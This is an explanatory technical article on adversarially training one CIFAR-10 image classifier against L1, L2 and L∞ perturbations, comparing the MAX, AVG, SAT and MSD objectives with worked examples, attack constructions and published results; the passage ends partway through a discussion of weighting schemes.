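# Training one image classifier against several kinds of adversarial attack: worst-case, averaged, sampled and steepest-descent objectives

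## Why one classifier must be trained against several attacks at once

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The attacker takes an image x with the correct label y, adds a small change δ, called the perturbation, and gives the classifier x + δ. The perturbation can be too small for a person to notice. Ordinary training offers no protection. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models, includes one normally trained network as a baseline. That network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

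Those test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that most research on this subject uses. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked throughout training and learns from the attacked images. It gives real resistance to the kind of attack used in training, but often very little to other kinds. Explaining why requires a way to measure the size of a perturbation.

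### Three measures of a small change

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all 3,072 values. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute change to any single value. For each norm, the perturbations of size at most ε form a ball with radius ε, and the attacker may use any perturbation in it. Each norm has its own ε, and the usual values on CIFAR-10 are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for L∞.

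These budgets allow very different changes. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white without changing the rest of the image. The L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. L2 attacks make moderate changes to part of the image. The table lists the size of one perturbation of each kind in all three norms.

| Perturbation | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
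|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values change by 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 1,536 values change by 0.0125, and 4 others by 0.05 | 19.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

Every row is on the edge of one ball and outside the other two, so no ball contains another. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, calculate that the L1 radius would have to grow from 12 to about 96 for the L1 ball to contain the L∞ ball. They also find that the L1 and L∞ balls together don't cover the L2 ball, because the largest L2 ball that fits inside their union has a radius of about 0.22, less than half the usual 0.5.

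L1 attacks tend to change a few pixels by a lot, but the L1 budget does not force them to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an L1 attack could move any one value while leaving its total budget unchanged. Against normally trained models, limits of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median 97% of the original success rate over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Adversarially trained models varied more in how sensitive they were to the limit.

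### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and Δ for the set of perturbations open to the attacker. Training then looks for the weights that solve

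$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner problem, the maximization, is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most for a given image and fixed weights. The outer problem, the minimization, is to adjust the weights so that this worst loss is low.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for solving the inner problem. It starts from a point inside the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how each colour value should change to raise the loss. It uses the gradient to take a small step, moves to the nearest point inside the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The form of the step depends on the norm.

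PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. RobustBench lists it at 44.04% against AutoAttack, a later and stronger ensemble of attacks, so PGD had been nearly as effective.

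The outer problem has a puzzle of its own. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so when the weights move, it moves too. One might expect the weight gradient to need a correction for that. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, removes the need. If δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y\big).$$

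The reason is that δ* maximizes the loss. Near a maximum, small shifts in δ barely increase the loss, so when the weights change slightly, we can ignore how the worst perturbation moves and count only the direct effect of the weights on the loss at δ*. So in practice, we find the perturbation, add it to the image, and take an ordinary training step on the result.

For neural networks this holds only approximately. PGD returns a good perturbation and not necessarily the best one, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal one can yield a useless direction for the weights, or even a gradient of zero. Ties cause a different difficulty. In the version of the theorem that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states, several perturbations may share the maximum. The theorem then gives a whole set of candidate gradients, made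 up of all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied perturbations. (That version also assumes a loss that is convex in the weights, which a deep network's is not.)

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations of an image both give a loss of 2.0. A training step on one might lower its loss to 1.9 but raise the other's to 2.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes this flaw to the reliance on a single adversarial example. When training uses several norms, near-ties between, for example, an L1 and an L∞ perturbation are a practical concern.

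Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) concede in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem "does not strictly apply", but they use the recipe anyway because they find that it works well in experiments, at least against the perturbations used in training.

### What training on one norm leaves open

Croce and Hein give figures for that qualification. They trained the same ResNet-18 network (a fairly small standard image model) on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time, then attacked each resulting model in all three norms at the usual radii. The figures are robust accuracies, the percentages of test images that a model still classified correctly under attack in a given norm.

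| Norm used in training | No attack | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The L∞-trained model keeps 48.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks but only 6.3% against L1 attacks. The L1-trained model is likewise weaker against L∞ attacks than against L1 attacks, though the gap is smaller. Both models do reasonably well against L2 attacks, which neither was trained on. This fits the geometry, because L2 perturbations share features with both L1 and L∞ perturbations, which look very different from each other. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Croce and Hein tested an L∞-trained ResNet-50 that kept 29.8% accuracy against L∞ attacks at radius 4/255 and 0.0% against L1 attacks at radius 255.

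Better L∞ training has not closed the gap. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at the same three radii. Two of the models they tested, from Wang and colleagues (2023) and Cui and colleagues (2024), are among RobustBench's ten best entries for L∞. Both kept 67.8% accuracy against L∞ attacks and about 71% against L2, but only 11.3% and 10.3%, respectively, against L1. An L∞-trained model from 2019 scored 51.0% against L∞ and 4.7% against L1, so the newer models gained about 17 points in the norm they were trained on but only about 6 in L1.

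Training against L2 attacks alone gives some robustness to L∞ and L1 attacks, but training against those attacks as well can add much more. In the same 2026 measurements, one L2-trained ResNet-18 kept 44.1% accuracy against L∞, 77.1% against L2 and 43.1% against L1. It beat the model that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms, which kept 35.5%, 58.9% and 41.3%. The two models were trained with different recipes, however, so a fairer test is to give one L2-trained network further training against the other attacks. Croce and Hein did this with a large network that stayed correct under all three attacks on 32.4% of images. Three more passes through the training data, now with L1 and L∞ attacks, raised this to 49.7%, while accuracy against L2 fell only from 81.7% to 79.2%.

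Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two separately trained classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither. They also prove, for a simple artificial task, that robustness to L1 and robustness to L∞ perturbations can be mutually exclusive, so a single model may have to trade one for the other.

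### The union threat model and union accuracy

A threat model is a precise statement of what the attacker may do. In the union threat model the attacker may choose, separately for each image, any perturbation from any of the balls:

$$\Delta = B_1(12)\,\cup\,B_2(0.5)\,\cup\,B_\infty(8/255).$$

The perturbation must still lie within one ball, so the threat model does not cover blends of scaled-down L1 and L∞ perturbations that fall outside all three. Tramèr and Boneh proved that blending different Lp perturbations gives the attacker no advantage against linear classifiers, and they found much the same for their CIFAR-10 networks.

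Union accuracy is the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every attack in every norm considered. It is the last column of the table above. Because one successful attack is enough to lose an image, union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-norm robust accuracy, and it can be far lower. Take five invented images:

| Image | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
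| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The model's accuracy is at least 60% under each norm and averages 67% across them, but only image 1 is still classified correctly when the attacker can choose the norm. Union accuracy depends on how the failures overlap. The L2 failure on image 5 doesn't lower it, because the L1 attack also breaks that image. If the two L∞ failures had also fallen on images 2 and 5, union accuracy would have been 60%.

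Both patterns occur in Croce and Hein's measurements. The L2-trained model has 25.3% accuracy against L1 attacks, its weakest norm, but its union accuracy is 20.9%, so about 4% of the test images withstood the L1 attack and were misclassified under another. For the L∞-trained model, both figures are 6.3%, so practically every image that withstood the L1 attack also withstood the others.

A union accuracy is hard to interpret without its radii. *S2O* (2026), on a training method that uses statistics of the model's weights, gives results for two sets of radii, one with an L∞ radius of 2/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5, the other with 8/255 and 1.5, and the two results can't be compared with each other. A measured union accuracy is also an upper limit, since a stronger attack might break more images. Even so, accuracy clearly falls when a classifier faces attacks in all three norms. On ImageNet-100,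 a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the method in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) classifies 73.58% of unaltered images correctly and has a union accuracy of 39.65%.

Training for union accuracy means solving the min-max problem over the union Δ. Standard PGD is not enough for this, because the union of the balls is not convex and PGD in any one norm explores only its own ball. The four training objectives compared here handle this differently. MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs a full attack in each norm and trains on the perturbation that gives the highest loss for each image. AVG, also theirs, runs the same attacks and trains on the average loss over all the resulting perturbations. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2021, draws one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only that attack. Multi steepest descent (MSD), from Maini and colleagues,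 runs a single attack that tries a step in every norm at each iteration and keeps the step that gives the highest loss.

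## Choosing the radii and building the attacks used in training

MAX, AVG, SAT and MSD combine attacks in different ways, but they all need a radius for each norm, a step that raises the loss, and a projection that returns the perturbation to its ball. The L∞ and L2 attacks are simple to build, but the textbook L1 attack is too weak to train on, and researchers needed several attempts to strengthen it.

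### Checking that no ball contains another

If one ball lies inside another, the smaller ball adds nothing to the union, and running attacks in its norm wastes computation. The check is to ask how large a perturbation from one ball can be in another norm. Let d be the number of colour values. An L∞ perturbation that changes every value by ε∞ has an L1 size of dε∞ and an L2 size of √d·ε∞. An L2 perturbation reaches its greatest L1 size, √d·ε₂, when it changes all values equally. A perturbation of a single value has the same size in all three norms. No ball contains another, then, if

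$$\varepsilon_\infty<\varepsilon_1<d\,\varepsilon_\infty,\qquad \varepsilon_\infty<\varepsilon_2<\sqrt d\,\varepsilon_\infty,\qquad \varepsilon_2<\varepsilon_1<\sqrt d\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

On CIFAR-10, the upper limits are 96.4 and 27.7 for the L1 radius and 1.74 for the L2 radius, and the usual radii are well below them.

Some published radii let one norm's ball contain another's. *S2O* uses two sets of radii, and in one of them the L∞ radius is only 2/255. Perturbations within that radius have an L2 norm of at most 0.43, so the L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the whole L∞ ball, and the union accuracy effectively covers only two norms. The other set narrowly avoids this problem, since its L2 radius of 1.5 is slightly below 1.74, the largest L2 norm in its L∞ ball.

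Even among radii that pass, the choice greatly affects the results. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) attacked the MSD-trained model of Maini and colleagues in the L1 norm. The model's accuracy was 46.5% at a radius of 12 and 58.2% at a radius of 8.

### One step and one projection for each norm

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α for the step size. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so the best step v is the one that makes v·g as large as possible while its size in the chosen norm is at most α. This is the steepest-descent step (in an attack, it goes uphill). The projection uses Euclidean distance to find the nearest point of the ball, whatever the norm. Maini and colleagues list both operations for the three norms:

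| Norm | Step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | α · sign(g) | Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε |
| L2 | α · g / (L2 norm of g) | If the L2 norm of δ exceeds ε, rescale δ to length ε |
| L1 | ±α in the one entry where g is largest in absolute value, with the sign of g there | Shrink all entries by a common threshold, stopping at zero |

The L∞ step changes every colour value by the same amount, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change and changing the other values as much does not increase it. The L2 step moves in the direction of the gradient. Each unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 norm no matter which colour value changes, so the best L1 step puts all the change where the gradient is steepest.

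The L1 projection needs a short calculation to find the threshold. Sort the absolute values of the entries of δ from largest to smallest, as γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … . Then compute

$$\rho=\max\Big\{j:\ \gamma_j>\tfrac1j\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{j}\gamma_r-\varepsilon\Big)\Big\},\qquad \eta=\tfrac1\rho\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{\rho}\gamma_r-\varepsilon\Big),$$

and replace each entry δᵢ by sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − η, 0). Take δ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and ε = 0.6. The threshold comes out at 0.15, and the projected perturbation is (0.35, 0.25, 0), whose entries sum to 0.6. The smallest change has disappeared altogether, which is why L1 attacks tend towards sparse perturbations. Code should apply this formula only when δ is outside the ball. For a perturbation inside it, η is negative and the "projection" would make the perturbation larger.

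Every colour value in the attacked image must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the values to this range after the projection gives the exact nearest point for L∞ attacks, but not for L1 attacks, where the error is large enough to matter.

### Why the plain L1 attack fails, and three repairs

The plain L1 step changes one of 3,072 colour values. Ten such steps with a step size of 1 can't use up a budget of 12, and fifty steps change at most 50 values, or 1.6% of the image. The attack also gets stuck if the chosen value is already at 0 or 1 and the gradient points out of the pixel range, because the step changes nothing and the next iteration picks the same value again.

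Tramèr and Boneh designed the Sparse L1 Descent attack (SLIDE) to solve both problems. It skips colour values that cannot move any further in the direction of the gradient. It then selects the gradient entries whose absolute value is at or above a chosen percentile q and moves the corresponding colour values by equal amounts, keeping the total L1 size of the step fixed. At the 99th percentile, one step changes about 31 values on CIFAR-10. On undefended models, SLIDE with a suitable percentile raised the loss far more than the plain attack.

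When the percentile q was held constant in training, however, the model overfitted to the attack and didn't become robust to L1 perturbations in general. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so a step could change between about 15 and 614 values. Maini and colleagues varied the number over a much narrower range. They drew an integer k between 5 and 20 and moved k values by α/k each. In their experience, the randomness also helped against gradient masking, where misleading gradients make a model look robust.

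Neither repair handles the pixel range properly, because both attacks project onto the L1 ball first and clip to the range afterwards. Clipping can leave budget unused that the attack could have spent on other values. Suppose an image has two colour values, 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.6, and the attack's step would raise them by 0.8 and 0.3. Projecting onto the ball gives (0.55, 0.05). The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.05), a perturbation of size 0.15. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.3), with a size of 0.4.

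Croce and Hein proved in 2021 that the two-stage method never gives a larger perturbation than the exact projection and often gives a smaller one. The exact projection has a simple form:

$$z_i=\operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,\,0),\;-x_i,\;1-x_i\big).$$

If λ = 0 already gives a perturbation within the budget, that perturbation is the solution. Otherwise, λ must be raised until the L1 size equals ε. Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection, while Croce and Hein sort the entries, which takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone. Attack success also depends on when the attack enforces its constraints. When Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any one value, projecting at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished perturbation.

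The pixel range also changes the best step. Since no value can leave the range 0 to 1, the best way to use an L1 budget is to push the value with the steepest gradient to the end of its range, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. On a random image a value can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 covers roughly 24 values. This partly justifies the denser steps that Tramèr and Boneh, and Maini and colleagues, had adopted for speed.

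L1-APGD, which Croce and Hein built from these results, combines the exact projection with steps like those of SLIDE, but adjusts the density of the steps (the share of values each one changes) as it runs. In its standard form, the first steps change a fifth of all values. At regular checkpoints, the attack counts how many values the best perturbation so far changes and sets the next steps to change two-thirds as many. The step size starts at the full radius of the ball. Whenever the density has stopped falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius. If the density is still falling, the attack resets the step size to its starting value and resumes from the best perturbation found.

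Croce and Hein compared different step budgets on two CIFAR-10 models, and on both, 25 steps of L1-APGD lowered accuracy more than 100 steps of SLIDE or of the attack from Maini and colleagues. When each attack ran for 100 steps, the MSD-trained model kept 53.2% accuracy against SLIDE and 49.7% against a version of L1-APGD that starts in larger balls. SLIDE was also weaker in newer measurements by Shirian and colleagues, who attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 with an L1 radius of 4 and recorded success rates of 96.0% for L1-APGD and 90.8% for SLIDE.

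The quality of the L1 attack used in training can determine whether the model becomes robust. The model that Maini and colleagues trained on L1 attacks alone had 69.1% accuracy against their own L1 attack, but only 7.9% when they also tested it with other attacks from the same ball. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with only ten steps of L1-APGD, starting from 5% of the values, and it had 60.3% accuracy against a strong ensemble of L1 attacks. They suspect that the older attack produces perturbations that are all about equally sparse, so the model isn't trained on the rest of the ball, but they say they have no final explanation. The overfitting that Tramèr and Boneh saw with a constant percentile is consistent with this explanation.

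### How many steps, and how large

The table lists the settings that three groups used to train on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh did not include L2 attacks in their CIFAR-10 training.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 10 steps | – | 20 steps of SLIDE |
| Maini and colleagues, 2020, separate attacks | 40 steps of 0.003 | 50 steps of 0.05 | 50 steps of 1.0 |
| Maini and colleagues, 2020, MSD (one attack of 50 steps) | step size 0.003 | step size 0.02 | step size 1.0 |
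| Croce and Hein, 2022, for MAX, AVG and MSD | 10 steps of ε/4 | 10 steps of ε/3 | 10 steps of SLIDE |

In their 2020 work, Maini and colleagues used radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, with some changes to rebalance MAX and AVG. The L∞ radius of 0.03 is slightly smaller than 8/255. For MAX, they also used a larger L∞ step of 0.005.

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so cutting 50 steps to 10 removes four-fifths of an attack's computation. Larger steps make up for much of the difference. Forty L∞ steps of 0.003 cover a total distance of 0.12, or four times the radius, while ten steps of ε/4 cover two and a half times the radius. In both cases the attack can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it. It helps to check this total distance before reducing the number of steps without enlarging them.

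L1 attacks often need more steps than the others. Tramèr and Boneh doubled their L1 steps to 20 because 10 did not produce a strong attack. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein (2022) used 5 steps for L∞ and L2 but 15 for L1. Evaluation needs more steps than training in every norm. Maini and colleagues evaluated with 100 steps for L∞, 500 for L2 and 100 for L1, with ten random restarts.

In their 2022 experiments, Croce and Hein ran SAT with APGD, which sets its own step sizes, but ran MAX, AVG and MSD with SLIDE and the fixed L∞ and L2 steps in the table. Some of the difference between SAT and the other schemes may therefore come from the attacks rather than the training objective.

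Recent work has largely settled on APGD. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for updating the weights and uses ten APGD steps on CIFAR-10, with the usual radii. Its L1 step changes the values with the largest gradient entries, and its multi-norm training draws one norm for each batch. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack takes 10 steps and the L1 attack takes 15. Scionis and colleagues still count APGD among the best attacks for L1 and L∞. They kept the sparse L1 step and the exact projection when they adapted it in 2026 to search for the smallest successful perturbation.

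### How strong each attack should be

A simple formula predicts how much each attack can raise the loss. Suppose that the loss is linear near the image, so that a perturbation δ raises it by g·δ, and ignore the pixel range. The L∞ attack moves every value by ε∞ in the direction of its gradient entry, which raises the loss by ε∞ times the sum of the absolute entries of g. The L2 attack moves a distance ε₂ along the gradient and gains ε₂ times the length of g. The L1 attack puts its whole budget into the steepest value and gains ε₁ times the largest absolute entry. In general,

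$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where the norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. Yan and colleagues use the same formula for the margin by which the correct class beats the others. An attack in a given norm is strong when the gradient is large in the dual norm.

The shape of the gradient therefore determines which attack is strongest. The table shows how much the loss rises for two gradients of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions.

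| Gradient | L∞ attack, ε = 0.03 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L1 attack, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: every entry is 0.018 | 1.66 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| One entry is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |

The L∞ attack is nearly eight times as strong as the L1 attack on the dense gradient, but the L1 attack is 400 times as strong as the L∞ attack on the gradient with a single nonzero entry. The pixel range greatly reduces the L1 attack's advantage, because the one pixel value that affects the loss can change by at most 1, so the attack gains at most 1 instead of 12.

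Between these extremes, take a gradient of length 1 with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere. The L∞ attack gains 0.03√k and the L1 attack gains 12/√k. The two are equal at k = 400, where both gain 0.6. The L2 attack always gains 0.5, so it is never the strongest of the three. The same is true of every other gradient. The squared length of g is at most its largest absolute entry times the sum of its absolute entries, which gives

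$$\varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}}\;\sqrt{\big(\varepsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_\infty\big)\big(\varepsilon_\infty\lVert g\rVert_1\big)} .$$

The last square root is the geometric mean of the L1 and L∞ gains, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. On a linear loss, the L2 attack can therefore be the strongest only if its radius is greater than √(ε₁ε∞). With these radii the fraction in front is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, so the L2 attack cannot be the strongest.

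Croce and Hein reached nearly the same threshold in 2022 from the geometry of the balls. A linear classifier that resists the L1 and L∞ attacks also resists every L2 perturbation up to a radius of about 0.6, well above the usual 0.5. To test this prediction on neural networks, which are not linear, Croce and Hein trained networks on L1 and L∞ attacks only, with pairs of radii from (6, 16/255) to (24, 4/255), all with the same product. The resulting models had similar L2 robustness, as the linear theory predicts. This makes √(ε₁ε∞) a useful second check when choosing radii. If the L2 radius is below it, separate L2 attacks may add little to the training.

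The formula gives what a perfect attack could achieve on a linear loss. A real attack may achieve less, and a scheme that compares losses can then choose the wrong perturbation. Suppose that for some image the best L1 perturbation would raise the loss by 1.0 and the best L∞ perturbation by 0.8, but the L1 attack achieves only 0.6. A scheme that trains on the highest loss will pick the L∞ perturbation, so the model is not trained on the type of perturbation that can raise its loss most. If this happens on most images, the model stays vulnerable to L1 attacks even though every training step ran one. AVG and SAT do not compare losses, so they still train on L1 perturbations, although weak ones.

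When Maini and colleagues trained MAX on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their L1 attack was weak, and they had to increase its iterations and restarts to get a reasonable model. MSD compares losses after every step, so its step sizes matter in the same way as the radii. On a linear loss, a full steepest-descent step of size α raises the loss by α times the dual norm of the gradient. To check the attacks in any of these schemes, one can run each on a partly trained model with the planned number of steps and again with ten times as many. If the extra steps raise the loss much more in one norm than in the others, that attack must be improved before its losses can be compared with the rest.

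## Training on the strongest attack for each image (MAX)

For each image, MAX runs every attack and trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss. With L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and a batch of 128 images, one training step goes as follows.

1. Hold the weights fixed and run a complete attack in each norm on every image. Each attack stays inside its own ball, so every image ends up with three perturbations.
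2. Compute the loss on all 384 perturbed images, with a separate value for each.
3. For each image, keep the perturbation with the highest loss and drop the other two.
4. Compute the gradient of the mean loss on the 128 kept images and update the weights once.

The kept batch can mix norms, with an L∞ perturbation on one image and an L1 perturbation on the next. For n training images, the objective is

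$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\delta\in B_p(\varepsilon_p)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Finding the maximum loss in each ball and then taking the largest is the same as maximizing the loss over the union of the balls. As Maini and colleagues note, MAX therefore finds the worst perturbation in the union if each attack finds the exact maximum in its own ball.

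That condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose that L1 is the worst norm for some image. If the L1 attack finds its true maximum, MAX gives the correct worst-case loss however badly the other two attacks do, because even their true maxima are lower. If the L1 attack misses its maximum by 0.4, MAX underestimates the worst-case loss by at most 0.4. So for each image, only the attack in the worst norm has to be strong, and that norm differs from image to image.

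Real attacks don't always find the strongest perturbation, and running them separately may contribute to this. Maini and colleagues call each attack "myopic" because it searches only one ball and ignores the extra room in the others. An L∞ attack can't pass through a point that only the L1 ball contains, even if a better perturbation lies beyond it. They designed MSD for this reason.

### Three averages of the same losses

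The phrase "worst-case loss over several norms" can mean two different things, and people also confuse both with a plain average. Write L_ip for the loss that the finished attack in norm p reaches on image i, and K for the number of norms. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_p L_{ip}\;\;\ge\;\;\max_p\frac1n\sum_i L_{ip}\;\;\ge\;\;\frac1{nK}\sum_i\sum_p L_{ip}.$$

MAX minimizes the left-hand quantity, which takes the worst norm for each image and then averages over images. The middle quantity averages over images first and then takes the worst norm for the whole dataset. The right-hand quantity averages over both images and norms, as AVG does.

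The order always holds. An image's worst loss is at least as high as its loss in any one norm, so the left-hand average is at least as high as the highest of the K per-norm averages. That highest average is at least as high as the mean of all K. The first two quantities are equal only if one norm is worst (or tied for worst) on every image, and the last two are equal only if all norms have the same average loss.

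Take a batch of three images with these losses:

| Image | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.97 |

MAX gives 1.97. Its update uses the L∞ perturbations of images 1 and 3 and the L1 perturbation of image 2, but no L2 perturbations.

L1 has the highest mean loss, 1.40, so an update on this mean uses the L1 perturbations of all three images. Image 2 still contributes its worst loss, but image 1 now contributes a loss of 0.5, from the attack that hurt it least, and the L∞ attack that raised its loss to 2.0 is not used. The choice of norm is also sensitive to small changes in a single image's loss. If the L1 loss on image 2 had been 2.2 instead of 2.4, the L1 mean would have dropped to 1.33 and the whole batch would have switched to L∞ perturbations,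 whereas MAX would still have chosen the same attack for each image.

The mean over norms is 1.31. All nine losses count equally, so the L1 loss of 2.4 on image 2 has a weight of one ninth instead of the one third it has under MAX.

A programmer can easily compute the middle quantity by accident. PyTorch, the most common library for this work, averages the cross-entropy loss over a batch by default, so code that runs three attacks and trains on the highest of the three returned losses minimizes the mean loss of the worst norm. MAX requires comparing the unaveraged losses image by image.

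Notation in the literature can also hide the difference. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts from a general problem in which a learner minimizes the largest of K losses, one for each "domain". If each domain is a norm and each loss is an average over the dataset, this is the middle quantity. For adversarial training, however, the paper puts the average over images outside the maximum, which gives MAX.

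### Why train on the worst attack

If we replace the loss with an error count, 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correct one, the left-hand quantity becomes the share of images that at least one attack breaks, which is one minus the union accuracy. The middle quantity becomes the highest error rate in any single norm, and the right-hand quantity becomes the average across norms. For the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained with MAX against L1 and L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the three error rates were 38.9%, 37.5% and 35.9%.

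MAX minimizes a smooth stand-in for the quantity that a security evaluation measures. An attacker who knows the model can try every norm on an image and submit whatever works. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes the worst-case objective as a defense against an attacker who uses the best attack in the union, and the average objective as a defense against one who picks a norm at random. The second kind of attacker seems unlikely outside a benchmark. Tramèr and Boneh consider the average error useful for showing trade-offs between perturbation types, but not the most appropriate measure for security.

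Jiang and Singh (2024) use the same reasoning in *RAMP* to explain why averaging, which does not specifically penalize worst-case behaviour, tends to give lower union accuracy. A model can lower its average loss by improving against attacks it already resists, but this does not lower its loss under MAX.

MAX optimizes for this target only on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy in training, far above its 61.1% union accuracy on test images.

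### Objections to MAX

With three norms, MAX discards two of every three finished perturbations before the weight update, so most of its computation goes to attacks it doesn't train on. Croce and Hein give this as a motivation for AVG, which trains on all of them. But MAX needs the discarded attacks to identify the worst one, and the model may have little to learn from them. The cross-entropy loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Image 1 has a loss of 0.5 under the L1 attack, which means that q is still 61% and the attack has failed. If the model later becomes weaker against L1 attacks, their losses will rise and MAX will start selecting them.

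Near-ties are more troublesome because a small change in the losses can switch which attack MAX trains on. On image 3 the losses are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, so a slightly luckier random start could have put the L2 attack ahead, and MAX would then have trained on a very different perturbation. This choice barely affects the value of the objective, but it can change the direction of the update, and lowering one of the tied losses may raise another. If that happens, MAX should pick the other perturbation the next time the image comes up, so the errors can cancel over many epochs (full passes through the training data), though training is less steady. Xiao and colleagues observed that the robust test accuracy of MAX fluctuated between epochs. Under simplifying assumptions about the loss, they also proved a bound on how fast the weight gradient can change. The least smooth norm sets the bound for the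 worst-case objective, whereas the bound for the average objective is the mean over the norms.

Wang and colleagues addressed the same instability in their 2019 paper. They give each attack a weight w_p, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights to maximize

$$\sum_p w_p L_{ip}\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_p\Big(w_p-\frac1K\Big)^2 .$$

Without the second term, all the weight goes to the highest loss, which is MAX. The second term penalizes unequal weights, and as γ grows the result approaches AVG. With γ = 1, the three images above get these weights:

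| Image | L∞ weight | L2 weight | L1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

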